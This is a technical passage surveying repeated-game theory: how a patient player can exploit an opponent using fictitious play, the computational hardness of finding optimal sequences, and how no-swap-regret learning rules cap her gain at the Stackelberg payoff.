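She should put off playing B until she has to. If she plays B and then T when he would reply L to both in either order, she could gain (1 − δ)(a − b) by playing T first. A patient player therefore plays T until one more T would make him switch to R, plays B once, and returns to T. This keeps the record just above the threshold at which he would switch, so he never plays R.

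If customers buy custom when they are indifferent, the firm's play in the first ten rounds is B, T, B, T, B, T, B, T, B, T. Its payoffs are 2, 3, 2, 3 and so on, averaging 2.5. Its discounted payoff is (2 + 3δ)/(1 + δ), or 2.47 at δ = 0.9. At the same discount factor, a firm that lets customers switch to generic and wins them back in alternate rounds earns 3/(1 + δ), or 1.58. A firm that best-replies in every round always makes low quality, so it earns 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted payoff of 1.2.

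The threshold of 1/3 applies only to the choice between repairing the record early and repairing it late. The firm can also leave the record unrepaired, which yields 3 − 2δ. The alternating plan yields (2 + 3δ)/(1 + δ), which is higher only when δ exceeds about 0.37.

Failing to plan ahead can lose her far more than this. Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game in which she gets 0 from T whatever the opponent does, 1 from BL, and some large payoff, say 10, from BR. B is always her best reply, but if she always plays it, he always plays L and she gets 1 per round. If she alternates between T and B, he plays R every time she plays B, and she averages 5. The loss from always best-replying grows with the payoff from BR, so it has no upper bound.

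### When winning him back costs too much

In the remaining case, a > c > d > b. B gives her more against R than against L, but T is her better action against either reply, so she loses c − d in every round she spends getting him to play L again.

Another swap shows that once she starts playing B against R, she should continue until he switches to L. If she plays B and then T while he replies R both times, she would have gained (1 − δ)(c − d) by playing T first, and the counts would have ended up the same. The alternative is to play T forever and get c.

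Her choice depends on her patience and on how far the record is from the line. Jehiel and Samuelson's example has a = 4, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2, with p* = 1/2. Manipulating him would bring an average of 4 and 2, which is 3, exactly what she gets by giving up. Raising a to 5 makes the problem less delicate. Suppose the record is such that n plays of B will bring him to indifference, at which point he plays L. After that she alternates between TL and BR. Her payoff from the whole plan is

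2 + 3δ^n/(1 + δ),

and it exceeds 3 when 3δ^n is greater than 1 + δ. If one B is enough, δ has to be above 0.5. If it takes two, the threshold is 0.77, for ten it is 0.96, and for a hundred it is 0.996. An impatient player with a poor record settles for TR in every round. But for any given record, a sufficiently patient player will put in the work, provided that the average of a and d she ends up with is greater than c.

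The ordering a > c > b > d combines this problem with the previous one. If the opponent is not already playing the reply a patient player wants, she first gets him to switch to it. She then plays B early enough to keep him from switching away.

### The limit payoff

For every game with two actions a side, Jehiel and Samuelson give her limit payoff against fictitious play as

max{ b, c, p* · max{a, c} + (1 − p*) · max{b, d} }.

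She can always get b in the limit by playing only B, and c by playing only T. The third term comes from keeping the record near the line. T then makes up a share p* of her play, and her payoff depends on which replies her actions meet. If she prefers to play T against L and B against R, she lets the record cross the line and come back, as in the zero-sum game, and gets a and d. If she prefers L for both actions, she keeps the record just above the line and gets a and b. If she prefers R for both, she keeps it just below and gets c and d. The only combination she can't arrange is T against R with B against L, because each of those moves pushes the record away from the line. This doesn't affect the formula, since an average of c and b is never more than the larger of the two, which she can get by playing a single action.

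No plan does better in the limit. The history of any plan up to any round can be split at the last time T's share of her play crossed p*. Up to that crossing, T's share was p*, give or take one step, so she can't have averaged more than the third term, even if he always gave the reply she preferred to each action. Since the crossing, he has given only one reply. If it was R, T's share of those rounds is at least p*, so her average is at most c or p*c + (1 − p*)d, whichever is larger. If it was L, T's share is at most p*, so her average is at most b or p*a + (1 − p*)b, whichever is larger. None of these bounds exceeds the formula, so her running average can exceed it only by a constant divided by the number of rounds. A discounted payoff is a weighted average of running averages, so it can exceed the formula by at most the same constant times 1 − δ.

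The table compares the result with what she could get by announcing a mix.

| Game | a, b, c, d | p* | Stackelberg payoff | Limit payoff against fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product choice | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Audit | 4, 0, 3, 4 | 4/5 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Zero-sum | 7, 3, 0, 5 | 2/9 | 3.89 | 5.44 |
| Costly to win him back | 5, 1, 3, 2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Fudenberg and Kreps | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/3 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

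The firm gets no more than its Stackelberg payoff. In Fudenberg and Kreps's game, however, a player can improve on the payoff of 3 from always playing T by playing T slightly more than a third of the time, just often enough to keep her opponent playing R. Jehiel and Samuelson obtain the same formula for opponents who do reason about commitment types, if there are enough different types. When each player has more actions, there is no single threshold frequency to follow, and the best sequence can be very hard to find.

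Jehiel and Samuelson assume that she can choose his reply when he is indifferent. If p* is irrational, he is never indifferent after the first round, because a ratio of two counts can't equal p*. If p* is a fraction, as in all the games here, ties recur, but a fixed rule for breaking them makes no difference in the limit. If customers buy generic when they are indifferent, the firm makes one extra high-quality product at the start, for a payoff of 0, and then keeps its record one step further from the threshold. In the zero-sum game, an opponent who breaks ties in favour of R only changes the order of the 7s and 5s.

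If he breaks ties at random, she can no longer predict what he will do at a tie. In the zero-sum game, the record returns to an exact tie once every nine rounds. If he tosses a coin each time, her best choice at the tie is B, which has an expected payoff of 4. Her average then falls from 49/9 to 48/9, which removes about a fourteenth of her gain over the value of the game. The firm loses nothing in the limit, because it can avoid ties altogether.

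### Why no announced mix does as well

Against fictitious play, the government audits in four rounds out of five, as often as under its best announced mix, but it audits exactly when the taxpayer cheats. An announced mix can't do this because it can't depend on what the opponent does in a given round.

This explains which games offer an extra gain. At the indifference frequency, an announced mix earns either p*a + (1 − p*)b or p*c + (1 − p*)d, depending on his reply. Against fictitious play she can choose the better reply for each action separately. If she prefers L when she plays T (a > c) and R when she plays B (d > b), the improvement over the better of the two mixes is

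min{ p*(a − c), (1 − p*)(d − b) }.

This is 0.8 in the audit game and 14/9 in the zero-sum game. In the product choice game, the firm wants customers to buy custom whatever it makes, so there is nothing to match. The improvement is a gain over the Stackelberg payoff only to the extent that it takes her above b and c, which she could get by announcing a single action. For example, in the game where winning him back is costly, the improvement is measured from a payoff of 3, which she could also get by announcing T.

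She can do this even though he keeps an accurate count, because the past frequencies he counts are, on average, a wrong prediction of her next move. He plays L while the running frequency of T is below p*, and a run of L ends when that frequency rises above p*. She must therefore have played T more often than p* during the run, and by the same reasoning she plays it less often than p* during a run of R. The frequency overshoots p* by at most one step per run, so if he switched only rarely, his average error would be negligible and she would earn no more than she could by announcing a mix. Her extra gain depends on making him switch constantly, as in the audit game, where he switches twice in every five rounds.

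Monderer, Samet and Sela (1997) proved in *Belief Affirming in Learning Processes* that a player who uses fictitious play always expects at least as much from the next round as he has averaged so far. The proof tracks the total that his current best action would have earned against all of the other player's past actions. Each round, this total rises by at least what he earned, because he could have stayed with the action he just used. It rises by more only when another action has become better, and he then switches. So if the share of rounds in which he switches tends to zero, the gap between his expected and average payoffs also tends to zero, however she plays.

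The customers in the product choice game never switch. They expect 1.5 and get 1.5, from an even split of good products worth 3 and bad ones worth 0. The taxpayer expects about −0.8 whether he cheats or not, which would be correct if the government audited at random four times in five. He averages −1.6, but his expectation never adjusts because it depends only on how often the government audits, not on when. In the zero-sum game, the opponent expects to lose 3.89 a round but loses 5.44. Monderer and colleagues also showed that if both players in a zero-sum game use fictitious play, their average payoffs converge to the value of the game. The opponent loses more than that here because he faces someone who predicts his next action instead of only counting his past ones.

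It matters a great deal whether the opponent counts her current action before he replies. He does in *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework*, by Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2021). The T that pushes T's share above p* then already meets R, and the B that brings it back below p* already meets L. T's share is now at most p* over a run of L and at least p* over a run of R, so with two actions a side she can't beat the best announced mix. Their optimal plan accordingly holds him to a single reply. In their example, she has two actions and he has three. She gets 6 if both use fictitious play, 7 if she repeats her best single action, and 14.17 if she plays her first action once in every six rounds. Vundurthy and colleagues describe 14.17 as more than the Stackelberg payoff, but they mean the pure Stackelberg payoff of 7. Someone who could announce a mix would also get 14.17.

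A real opponent might notice that he is being exploited. A taxpayer who recorded both sides' actions would see that the government audited him every time he cheated and never when he was honest. Fudenberg and Kreps raise this objection against fictitious play in general, using a game in which two players who both follow the rule fail to coordinate in every round, yet each still believes that the other is mixing at random. Fudenberg and Kreps doubt that anyone would overlook such a striking pattern. They add that when both players use fictitious play and each has two actions, perfect correlation of this kind requires a coincidence in the payoffs. A player who deliberately exploits the rule can produce the correlation without that coincidence.

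The objection has less force when the opponent is a succession of people who see only her totals. The pattern links her actions to the replies of earlier taxpayers, and nobody can detect it from the number of audits alone. Jehiel and Samuelson make the related point that the sequence of her own actions could eventually lead an opponent to doubt that she draws them independently, but the totals could not. An opponent also doesn't need to notice the pattern to protect himself. *Conditional Universal Consistency* presents the argument that anyone who can predict a deterministic rule can defeat it, and that versions of fictitious play that randomise a little do not have this weakness.

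## Games with more actions: finding the best sequence against a learner who counts

When each side has two actions, the patient player only has to track which side of a single line her record of past actions falls on. With three or more, the opponent's best replies divide the possible records into several regions, and she may have to pass through one where she earns little to reach one where she earns a lot. Ahmadi and colleagues treat finding the best sequence of actions as a computational problem. The patient player knows both players' payoffs and how the opponent chooses replies from the counts. She looks for the sequence with the highest total payoff, without discounting, over a fixed number of rounds, N.

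They measure her success by the deception bonus:

deception bonus = highest total from any sequence − N · (Stackelberg payoff).

In their terms, deception means building a record that leads an opponent to expect the wrong thing, like a pool shark who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money. Randomising is not deceptive in itself, because a player who announces a mix hides her next action without making her opponent believe anything false.

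### The best announced mix

The second term of the bonus is easy to compute. Vundurthy and colleagues do it with one linear program for each of the opponent's actions. Each program finds the mix that pays her most against one reply, under the constraint that this reply is at least as good for him as every other. She then picks the program with the highest value. These are the payoffs in their example from the previous section, with hers first:

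| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
| **B** | 5, 1 | 15, 8 | 7, 9 |

Let p be the probability of T. He prefers L when p is at least 0.7, C when it is between 1/6 and 0.7, and R when it is at most 1/6. Her payoff is 5 + p against L, 15 − 5p against C and 7 + p against R. The three programs therefore give maximum payoffs of 6, 14.17 and 7.17, so she does best by playing T one time in six.

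Holding the opponent to one reply, as Vundurthy and colleagues do, is not always best if he has to reply before he sees her current action. Ahmadi and colleagues study opponents of this kind, and one of their examples is a matching game with a safe option for the opponent, where e is a tiny positive number:

| | L | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, e |
| **B** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, e |

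If she announces an even mix, he takes the safe option C and she gets 0. If she favours T or B enough to draw him away from C, she loses on average. Her Stackelberg payoff is therefore 0, but she can earn about 1/2 per round by choosing the right sequence of actions.

### The dynamic program

If she has k_A actions, a game of N rounds has k_A^N possible sequences, or about 10³⁰ for two actions and 100 rounds. But a learner who ignores order treats all sequences with the same counts alike, which is why the history swap worked. So for each set of counts, she only needs to remember the most profitable sequence that produces it.

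Let V(n₁, …, n_k) be the highest total she can have earned by the time she has played action 1 n₁ times, action 2 n₂ times and so on. Her latest action must have been one of those she has played at least once. If it was action i, the record just before had one fewer i, and the opponent was replying to that record. This gives the recursion

V(n₁, …, n_k) = max over i of { V(…, n_i − 1, …) + u(i, f(…, n_i − 1, …)) },

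where f is his learning rule, u is her payoff, and V is 0 for the empty record. If f returns a mix, u is her expected payoff. After filling in all the counts that add up to N, she takes the largest entry and traces the choices backwards to recover the sequence.

In the matching game, a fictitious-play opponent plays R if she has played T more often, L if she has played B more often, and C if the counts are equal. The first round is an exception: everything is tied, and he plays L. The table gives V for games of up to four rounds, with his next reply in brackets.

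| | 0 × T | 1 × T | 2 × T | 3 × T | 4 × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 × B** | 0 (L) | 1 (R) | 0 (R) | −1 (R) | −2 |
| **1 × B** | −1 (L) | 2 (C) | 2 (R) | 1 | |
| **2 × B** | −2 (L) | 2 (L) | 3 | | |
| **3 × B** | −3 (L) | 1 | | | |
| **4 × B** | −4 | | | | |

The entry for two Ts and one B is 2, the larger of two possible totals. If her last action was T, she had played one of each before it, for a best total of 2, and he was about to play C, so her total is 2 + 0. If her last action was B, she had played two Ts before it, for a total of 0, and he was about to play R, so her total is 0 + 1. The best total after four rounds is 3, which she gets by playing T, B, T, B for payoffs of 1, 1, 0 and 1. If she keeps alternating, her total after N rounds is 1 plus half of N, rounded down.

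The table has on the order of N^{k_A} entries. Filling each one requires comparing up to k_A predecessors, and Ahmadi and colleagues allow k_A · k_B steps to work out the learner's reply to each, where k_B is the number of his actions. The running time is therefore of order k_A² · k_B · N^{k_A}. For 100 rounds, there are 5,151 entries with two actions, 176,851 with three and about 47 trillion with ten, so the method suits long games with few actions. Discounting would only require multiplying each new payoff by the right power of δ, which is known because the counts add up to the number of rounds played.

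### From no bonus to an unlimited one

The matching game shows that the bonus can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even if no payoff is larger than 1. Other games have no bonus. In an example from Ahmadi and colleagues, the opponent prefers L whatever she does. She would get 10 from playing T against R, but he never plays R, so the best she can do is play B against L and get 1 per round, which she could also get by announcing B in advance.

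The product choice game is almost as unrewarding. If customers buy custom when they are indifferent, the recursion gives the firm a total of 2.5N when N is even and 2.5N + 0.5 when N is odd, because the firm can then finish with an extra low-quality product.

At the other extreme, the bonus is unbounded if payoffs are unbounded. Suppose the matching game gives her a third action, Done, which pays her a jackpot if he plays C and nothing otherwise, while he loses whatever she wins. She plays T and B once each, which ties the counts and makes him choose C, and then she plays Done. An announced mix can include Done only with a tiny probability, since otherwise he would avoid C. Even summed over the whole game, that probability stays below any small amount one chooses. The loss from the jackpot permanently counts against C in his records, so he then alternates between L and R, and she wins 1 in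 every round instead of every other round.

In both versions of the matching game, best-replying to his next action is optimal for her. In another game, described in the previous section, that policy earns her much less than alternating between two actions. Short repeating cycles like this are also optimal in every two-action game from that section whose indifference frequency is rational. Ahmadi and colleagues show that such cycles can fail completely in games with more actions.

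Their construction uses prime numbers. In the smallest version, she has actions P₁, P₂ and Done, and she earns something only when she plays Done against the opponent's third column. His first column gains 2 points each time she plays P₁ and loses 3 each time she plays P₂, and his second column does the opposite. He chooses the third column when the first two both stand at zero. To bring them there, she must play P₁ three times and P₂ twice, so she can't earn anything before round 6. With more actions, she has to balance several such pairs of columns at once, and the number of rounds grows with the product of the primes. For the four primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, she has five actions and needs 12,901 rounds. A cycle whose length is only polynomial in the number of actions and the size of the payoffs never balances the columns, so it earns her nothing.

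### Cycles of best replies

Jehiel and Samuelson sketch a class of larger games in which a cycle does work. She has actions T, M and B, and he has L, C and R. T makes R his best reply, and her own best reply to R is M. M makes C his best reply, and hers to C is B. B makes L his best reply, and hers to L is T, which closes the loop. Suppose also that some mix p* leaves him indifferent between L, C and R and that he has no fourth action that does better. Then, they argue, she can keep him close to indifference and always meet his reply with her own best one, for a limit payoff of

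p*(T) · u(T, L) + p*(M) · u(M, R) + p*(B) · u(B, C).

Rock-paper-scissors fits this pattern, with p* at one third each. If he opens with rock, she plays paper. He replies to her paper with scissors, and she plays rock. She has now played paper once and rock once, so his best choice is paper, and she plays scissors. All three counts are equal again and the cycle restarts. She wins every round, whereas an announced mix would give her an average of 0 at best. If he breaks the three-way ties at random, she breaks even on average in the first round of each cycle and still wins the other two.

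The sketch needs one more condition, which is that he earns no more on average from the cycle than he would expect against p*. Monderer, Samet and Sela proved that a player who uses fictitious play never expects less than he has averaged so far, and if her frequencies settle at p*, his expectation settles at what p* would give him. In rock-paper-scissors, he expects 0 and gets −1, so the condition holds. With two actions a side, it always holds, because she catches him each time on the worse of his two replies. But suppose his payoffs are as follows.

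| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| **M** | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The best replies form the required cycle, and if she mixes evenly, he is indifferent and averages −1/3. But TL, MR and BC each give him 0, more than −1/3, so she can't follow the cycle and also keep her frequencies near one third. If she best-replies to him in every round, each run of the same action lasts about twice as long as the one before, and the frequencies never settle. Unless the three pairs give her the same payoff, the formula no longer describes what she earns.

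### Opponents with a limited memory

If the opponent counts only her last m actions, the prime-number construction no longer works, because some repeating cycle is always optimal in the long run. But the order of her actions now matters. His reply still depends only on the counts, but the oldest action drops out of his memory after each round, and she needs to know which one it is. The exact dynamic program must therefore track the last m actions in sequence. It takes time of order k_A^{m+2} · k_B · N, which is manageable only for short memories.

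To find the best cycle, Ahmadi and colleagues draw a graph with a node for every possible memory and an arrow for every action, labelled with her payoff. A standard algorithm by Karp then finds the loop with the highest average. Memories of one round make the method easy to follow. In the product choice game, a customer with such a memory buys generic after a low-quality product and custom after a high-quality one. There are three loops:

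- always low quality, which averages 1,
- always high quality, which averages 2,
- alternating, which averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5.

So a customer who remembers only the last round keeps the firm at high quality in every round. If he remembers two rounds and buys the custom product when one was high quality and the other low, the firm again averages 2.5 by alternating between high and low quality. In the audit game, a one-round memory doesn't protect the taxpayer. He is honest after an audit and cheats after a round without one, so the government audits every other round and gets 4 each time. Previously it had to audit four rounds in five.

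With payoffs between 0 and H, repeating the best loop gives her a total within (3k_A^m + m) · H of the true optimum, however long the game lasts. The time needed to find the loop still grows exponentially with m. Another of their algorithms searches all sequences of length m/ε for the one with the highest payoff after its first m rounds, and repeats it. It guarantees her at least (1 − ε)(OPT − mH), where OPT is the best possible total. Its running time doesn't depend on the game's length, but it also grows exponentially with m.

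For long memories, an approximation algorithm guarantees at least half of OPT. It divides the game into blocks of m rounds, the length of his memory, so that what she earns in a block depends only on her actions in that block and the one before it. In an optimal sequence, either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks earn at least half of the total, so she can use every other block only to prepare his memory and collect in the next. A dynamic program finds the best pair of blocks by tracking two sets of counts, one for the preparatory actions he still remembers and one for the actions she has played since. With two actions per player and a memory of 50 rounds, it takes at most about 136 million steps, while the exact method would have to consider 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible memories. Whether any algorithm can guarantee more than half of OPT in time polynomial in m is an open question.

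### When she doesn't know the rule

Now suppose she doesn't know exactly how he learns, but has a list of F possible rules, each with memory m. If none of the rules randomises, she can play m actions to which at least two rules respond differently, cross out the rules that his reply contradicts, and repeat. This takes up to about m · F rounds. A single reply from an opponent who randomises may rule out nothing, so Ahmadi and colleagues treat the problem as a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Each arm is the best two-block sequence against one of the rules, and a bandit algorithm gradually shifts towards the arms with higher payoffs.

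She gets at least half of OPT, less an amount of order √(F · m · N) + m, which becomes negligible in a long game. This guarantee assumes that her payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that she can clear his memory by playing a blank action, worth zero to both sides, m times, though few real games have such an action.

A short list of the opponent's possible payoffs helps a lot. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) considers a player who knows that her opponent uses fictitious play but doesn't know his payoffs. She seeks only a mix of actions whose payoff is within ε of the best among nearby mixes. In some games, any method needs at least e^{C/ε} rounds on average to find one, for some constant C > 0. The number of actions in these games has to grow as ε shrinks, so the result doesn't rule out fast learning in small games.

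### Why there is no fast general method

The dynamic program is slow when she has many actions, and this is probably unavoidable. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) proved that exploiting fictitious play is computationally hard. The proof encodes the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can get within a fraction ε of her best total in time polynomial in the size of the game, the number of rounds and 1/ε. But the proof only shows that it is hard to tell a total of N from a total of N − 1, and one point would hardly matter to a player in a long game.

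Ahmadi and colleagues prove a much stronger result for zero-sum games. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of her best total, or come within N^α of it for any constant α below 1. They encode 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables so that every clause in a list contains at least one true statement. For each variable, she has one action that sets it to true and another that sets it to false. She also has an action called Done, which gives her a large payoff if the opponent plays Done too. The game lasts n + 1 rounds. In the first n, she spells out an assignment, and the opponent's scores depend on whether it satisfies every clause.

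With three variables, his Done column has a score of −3 after three rounds. A variable's column has a score of −4 if she has set that variable once and −2 if she has set it twice. A clause's column has a score of −4 or lower if her assignment satisfies the clause and 0 if it doesn't. He picks the column with the highest score, so he plays Done only if she has set each variable once and satisfied every clause. An algorithm that could find her the jackpot, or even a fixed fraction of it, would therefore solve 3-SAT. The proof uses many copies of this game side by side to rule out the additive guarantee.

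The jackpot in this proof has to be far larger than everything else she could earn. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether zero-sum games stay hard if all payoffs are whole numbers that grow more slowly than N.

Planning is still hard against a learner who adjusts more smoothly than fictitious play, which can switch its reply after a single action. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) show this in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*. Their opponent uses multiplicative weights, a rule that also depends only on action counts. It plays each action with a probability proportional to e^{η · score}, where the score is what the action would have earned so far and η sets how fast the learner reacts. By encoding a version of the travelling salesman problem in which all distances are 1 or 2, they prove that, unless P = NP, a polynomial-time planner must in some games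 fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount per round. This is true even for learners who change very slowly.

Efficient algorithms exist for some special cases, such as multiplicative weights when both players have two actions, and learners with a small memory. The 2024 paper by Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis adds zero-sum games against the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. In these games, the optimizer's best plan is to use one fixed mix of actions throughout, which she can compute in polynomial time. Her total gain over the value of the game is at most ln(k_B)/η.

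### The bonus in random games

These examples were all designed to illustrate a point, so Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus against fictitious play in games with random payoffs, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They varied the number of actions in 25-round games and, in a separate set of experiments, the number of rounds in games with three actions per player. They ran 500 trials for each setting.

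Ahmadi and colleagues found a much larger average bonus in zero-sum games than in games where they drew the two players' payoffs independently. The bonus grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds in both kinds of game. In zero-sum games it also rose with the number of actions, and they attribute this to her better chance of having a high-paying answer to whatever the learner is about to play. The best of three random payoffs averages 0.5 and the best of ten averages 0.82, while the value of such a game averages 0 whatever its size. Pure equilibria also become rarer as the number of actions grows, which gives the learner fewer safe actions to settle on. A random zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium about 67 per cent of the time with two actions a side, 30 per cent with three and 4 per cent with five.

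When the payoffs were independent, the bonus stayed low and roughly flat as the number of actions rose. More actions also mean more outcomes that suit both players, and she can reach those by announcing what she will do.

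## Learning rules that cap the patient player's gain

In the audit game, the matched play that exploits fictitious play leaves the taxpayer with an average payoff of −1.6. Against the same audits, he would have averaged −0.8 by always cheating or by always being honest. Some learning rules guarantee him at least what a best reply to the government's overall mix earns, which here is −0.8. The number of actions he has determines whether such a guarantee also prevents the patient player from earning more than her Stackelberg payoff.

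### External and swap regret

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews two ways of measuring what a learner has missed. Suppose that in round t of N she plays a_t, he plays b_t, and his payoff is v. His external regret compares his average payoff with that of the best single action:

external regret = max over b of (1/N) Σ [v(a_t, b) − v(a_t, b_t)].

His swap regret lets him choose a separate replacement f(b) for each action b, and apply it wherever he used b:

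swap regret = max over f of (1/N) Σ [v(a_t, f(b_t)) − v(a_t, b_t)].

A learning rule has no external regret, or no swap regret, if that regret per round tends to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the patient player does. A rule with no swap regret also has no external regret, because replacing every action with b is one of the replacements allowed in swap regret. Swap regret is unrelated to a history swap.

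A learner with no external regret earns, in the long run, at least as much as a best reply to the patient player's overall action frequencies. No deterministic rule, including fictitious play, guarantees this. In Hartline's proof, an adversary predicts the learner's action each round and gives it a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The learner earns nothing, but he used at least one of his actions in no more than half the rounds, and always playing that action would have earned him at least 1/2 per round. With multiplicative weights, which randomises, the expected external regret per round over N rounds is at most 2h√(ln k_B / N), where h is the range of the learner's payoffs and k_B is the number of his actions.

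In a zero-sum game this is all the protection he needs, since she can only gain what he loses. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies how much she can still gain, using the example of a goalkeeper who leans towards the side that has worked best so far and a kicker who knows his rule. The kicker can exploit his adjustments by alternating sides in the right way, but her total gain over N kicks grows only like √N, so her average gain per kick approaches zero. Random errors in the goalkeeper's records don't necessarily protect him any further. The paper shows that, for a standard learning rate, she can still gain on the order of √N when the errors average out to zero, provided that she has some mix that beats his average response.

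### Where the government's extra payoff comes from

Although the audit game isn't zero-sum, the taxpayer's regret accounts for everything the patient player gains. The taxpayer has two possible replacements under the matched play.

| His action | Share of rounds | Audits in those rounds | His payoff | Payoff from the other action | Gain, averaged over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat | 4/5 | always | −2 | −1 | 0.8 |
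| Honest | 1/5 | never | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |

His external regret is 0.8, because it compares his play with a single fixed action, which would replace only his cheating or only his honesty. His swap regret is 1.6, because it allows both replacements at once.

Now let the government play in any way it likes. If it audits a share p of the rounds in which he cheats, it averages 4p in them, and he would gain 5p − 4 per round by being honest instead. These are linked by

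4p = 3.2 + 0.8 · (5p − 4).

If it audits a share q of his honest rounds, it averages 4 − q in them, he would gain 4 − 5q by cheating, and

4 − q = 3.2 + 0.2 · (4 − 5q).

Write G_L for what he would gain, averaged over the whole game, by replacing cheating with honesty, and G_R for the reverse. Weighting the two equations by how often he cheats and how often he is honest gives

government's average = 3.2 + 0.8 · G_L + 0.2 · G_R.

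Under the matched play this is 3.2 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 4. Neither G_L nor G_R can exceed the taxpayer's external regret r, so the government never averages more than 3.2 + r. The taxpayer's payoffs range from −2 to 4, so if he uses multiplicative weights, r is at most about 10/√N. This caps the government's expected average at 3.30 over 10,000 rounds and 3.21 over a million. Over 100 rounds, the bound of 4.2 is useless because the government can't earn more than 4.

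A similar bound holds with discounting if his regret is at most K/√N after every number of rounds N, not only at a planned end. The government's discounted payoff is a weighted average of its running averages, where the average after N rounds has weight (1 − δ)² · N · δ^(N−1). Under these weights, 1/√N averages at most √(1 − δ), so the discounted payoff is at most 3.2 + K√(1 − δ). With K = 10, the bound is 3.3 at δ = 0.9999 and 3.52 at δ = 0.999, but at δ = 0.99 it is again too weak to be useful.

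### The general cap

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a learner with no swap regret limits the patient player to her Stackelberg payoff, however many actions each side has. Hartline gives a short version of the proof, which groups the rounds by the learner's action. He plays b in a share β_b of the rounds, and in those rounds the best replacement for b would gain him ρ_b per round. Her actions in those rounds form a mix, and b is within ρ_b of a best reply to it.

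The most she can earn from such a mix is the solution of a linear program in which ρ_b appears in a single constraint. If ρ_b is 0, then b is an exact best reply and she gets at most her Stackelberg payoff S, by definition. The solution of a linear program changes piecewise linearly with a constraint of this kind, so there is a constant C, depending only on the game, such that she earns at most S + C · ρ_b in the group. Averaging over the groups gives

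her average ≤ Σ β_b · (S + C · ρ_b) = S + C · (swap regret).

In the audit game, C is 0.8. The right-hand side tends to S as his swap regret tends to zero. Under a mild condition on his payoffs, she can make the reply she wants strictly best for him, so she can also secure about S by repeating her best mix until he learns that reply. Her limit payoff is therefore S, and the per-round deception bonus of Ahmadi and colleagues tends to zero against a rule like this.

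The cap can take a long time to bind, because C can be very large. In Hartline's example, the patient player chooses between Up and Down. She gets 1 when she plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets a tiny amount e when he plays Right and she plays Up, and 0 otherwise. Her Stackelberg payoff is 0, since any chance of Up makes Right his best reply. A learner who tolerates a regret of e can play Left forever while she plays Up, which gives her 1 in every round, so C is 1/e. If e is 0.01 and his rule allows for payoffs of up to 1, the multiplicative-weights bound falls below e only after about 28,000 rounds.

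### Why three actions are different

When the learner has two actions, replacing one everywhere it was played means always playing the other. External regret therefore covers every possible replacement, and Deng and colleagues show that having no external regret is enough to cap the patient player's payoff in any such game. It is not always enough when the learner has three actions.

Their counterexample concerns mean-based learners, a class that Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg defined in 2018. A learner is γ-mean-based if he plays an action with probability at most γ whenever its average score so far is more than γ below another action's. Multiplicative weights is mean-based, with a γ that shrinks as the game gets longer. So is fictitious play, which never plays an action whose average score is below another's. In the following game, e is again a small positive number.

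| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, e | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **B** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The patient player wants to play B against Right. If she announces B with a probability above 1/2, her opponent plays Mid and she gets −2. If the probability is 1/2 or less, she doesn't play B against Right often enough to make up for playing T against Right, so she averages at most 0. Her Stackelberg payoff is therefore 0.

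Against a mean-based learner, the patient player plays T for the first half of the game and B for the second. The example below shows the game with e = 0.1, 1,000 rounds, and a learner who uses fictitious play and starts with Left.

| Rounds | She plays | He plays | Her payoff per round | Scores of Left, Mid and Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | T | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | B | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
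| 551–1,000 | B | Right | 2 | −450, 0, 0 |

She averages 0.9. Mid is the best reply to B, but it falls so far behind in the first half that it only catches up as the game ends. A learner using multiplicative weights shifts from Left to Right gradually instead of all at once, which lowers her payoff in a vanishing share of the rounds. Deng and colleagues let e shrink along with γ, so her average tends to 1.

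The learner's total payoff is 0, and the final scores show that no single action would have earned more, so his external regret is zero. But he played Right 450 times, always against B, and Mid would have given him 1 each time, so his swap regret is 0.45 per round. External regret doesn't capture this because always playing Mid would also have replaced his 550 plays of Left, losing him 450 there and canceling the gain. C is 2 in this game, so she earned exactly the general cap of 0 + 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 per round.

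A learner can do much worse in an auction. Braverman and colleagues showed that a seller can extract the full value of everything a buyer wins if the buyer chooses bids with a mean-based rule.

Nobody has a general method for finding how much she can get from a mean-based learner. Deng and colleagues treat the vector of his actions' scores as a point that she steers through regions, with a different action scoring highest in each. They conjecture that she needs at most as many steps as he has actions, either in a single pass or in a loop that she repeats, possibly making it larger each time. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extend the earlier hardness result for multiplicative weights to a broad class of mean-based rules, and show that it holds even if she may use a mixed action in every round. This hardness does not protect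 the learner from the plan in the table, which requires no computing.

### A rule with no swap regret

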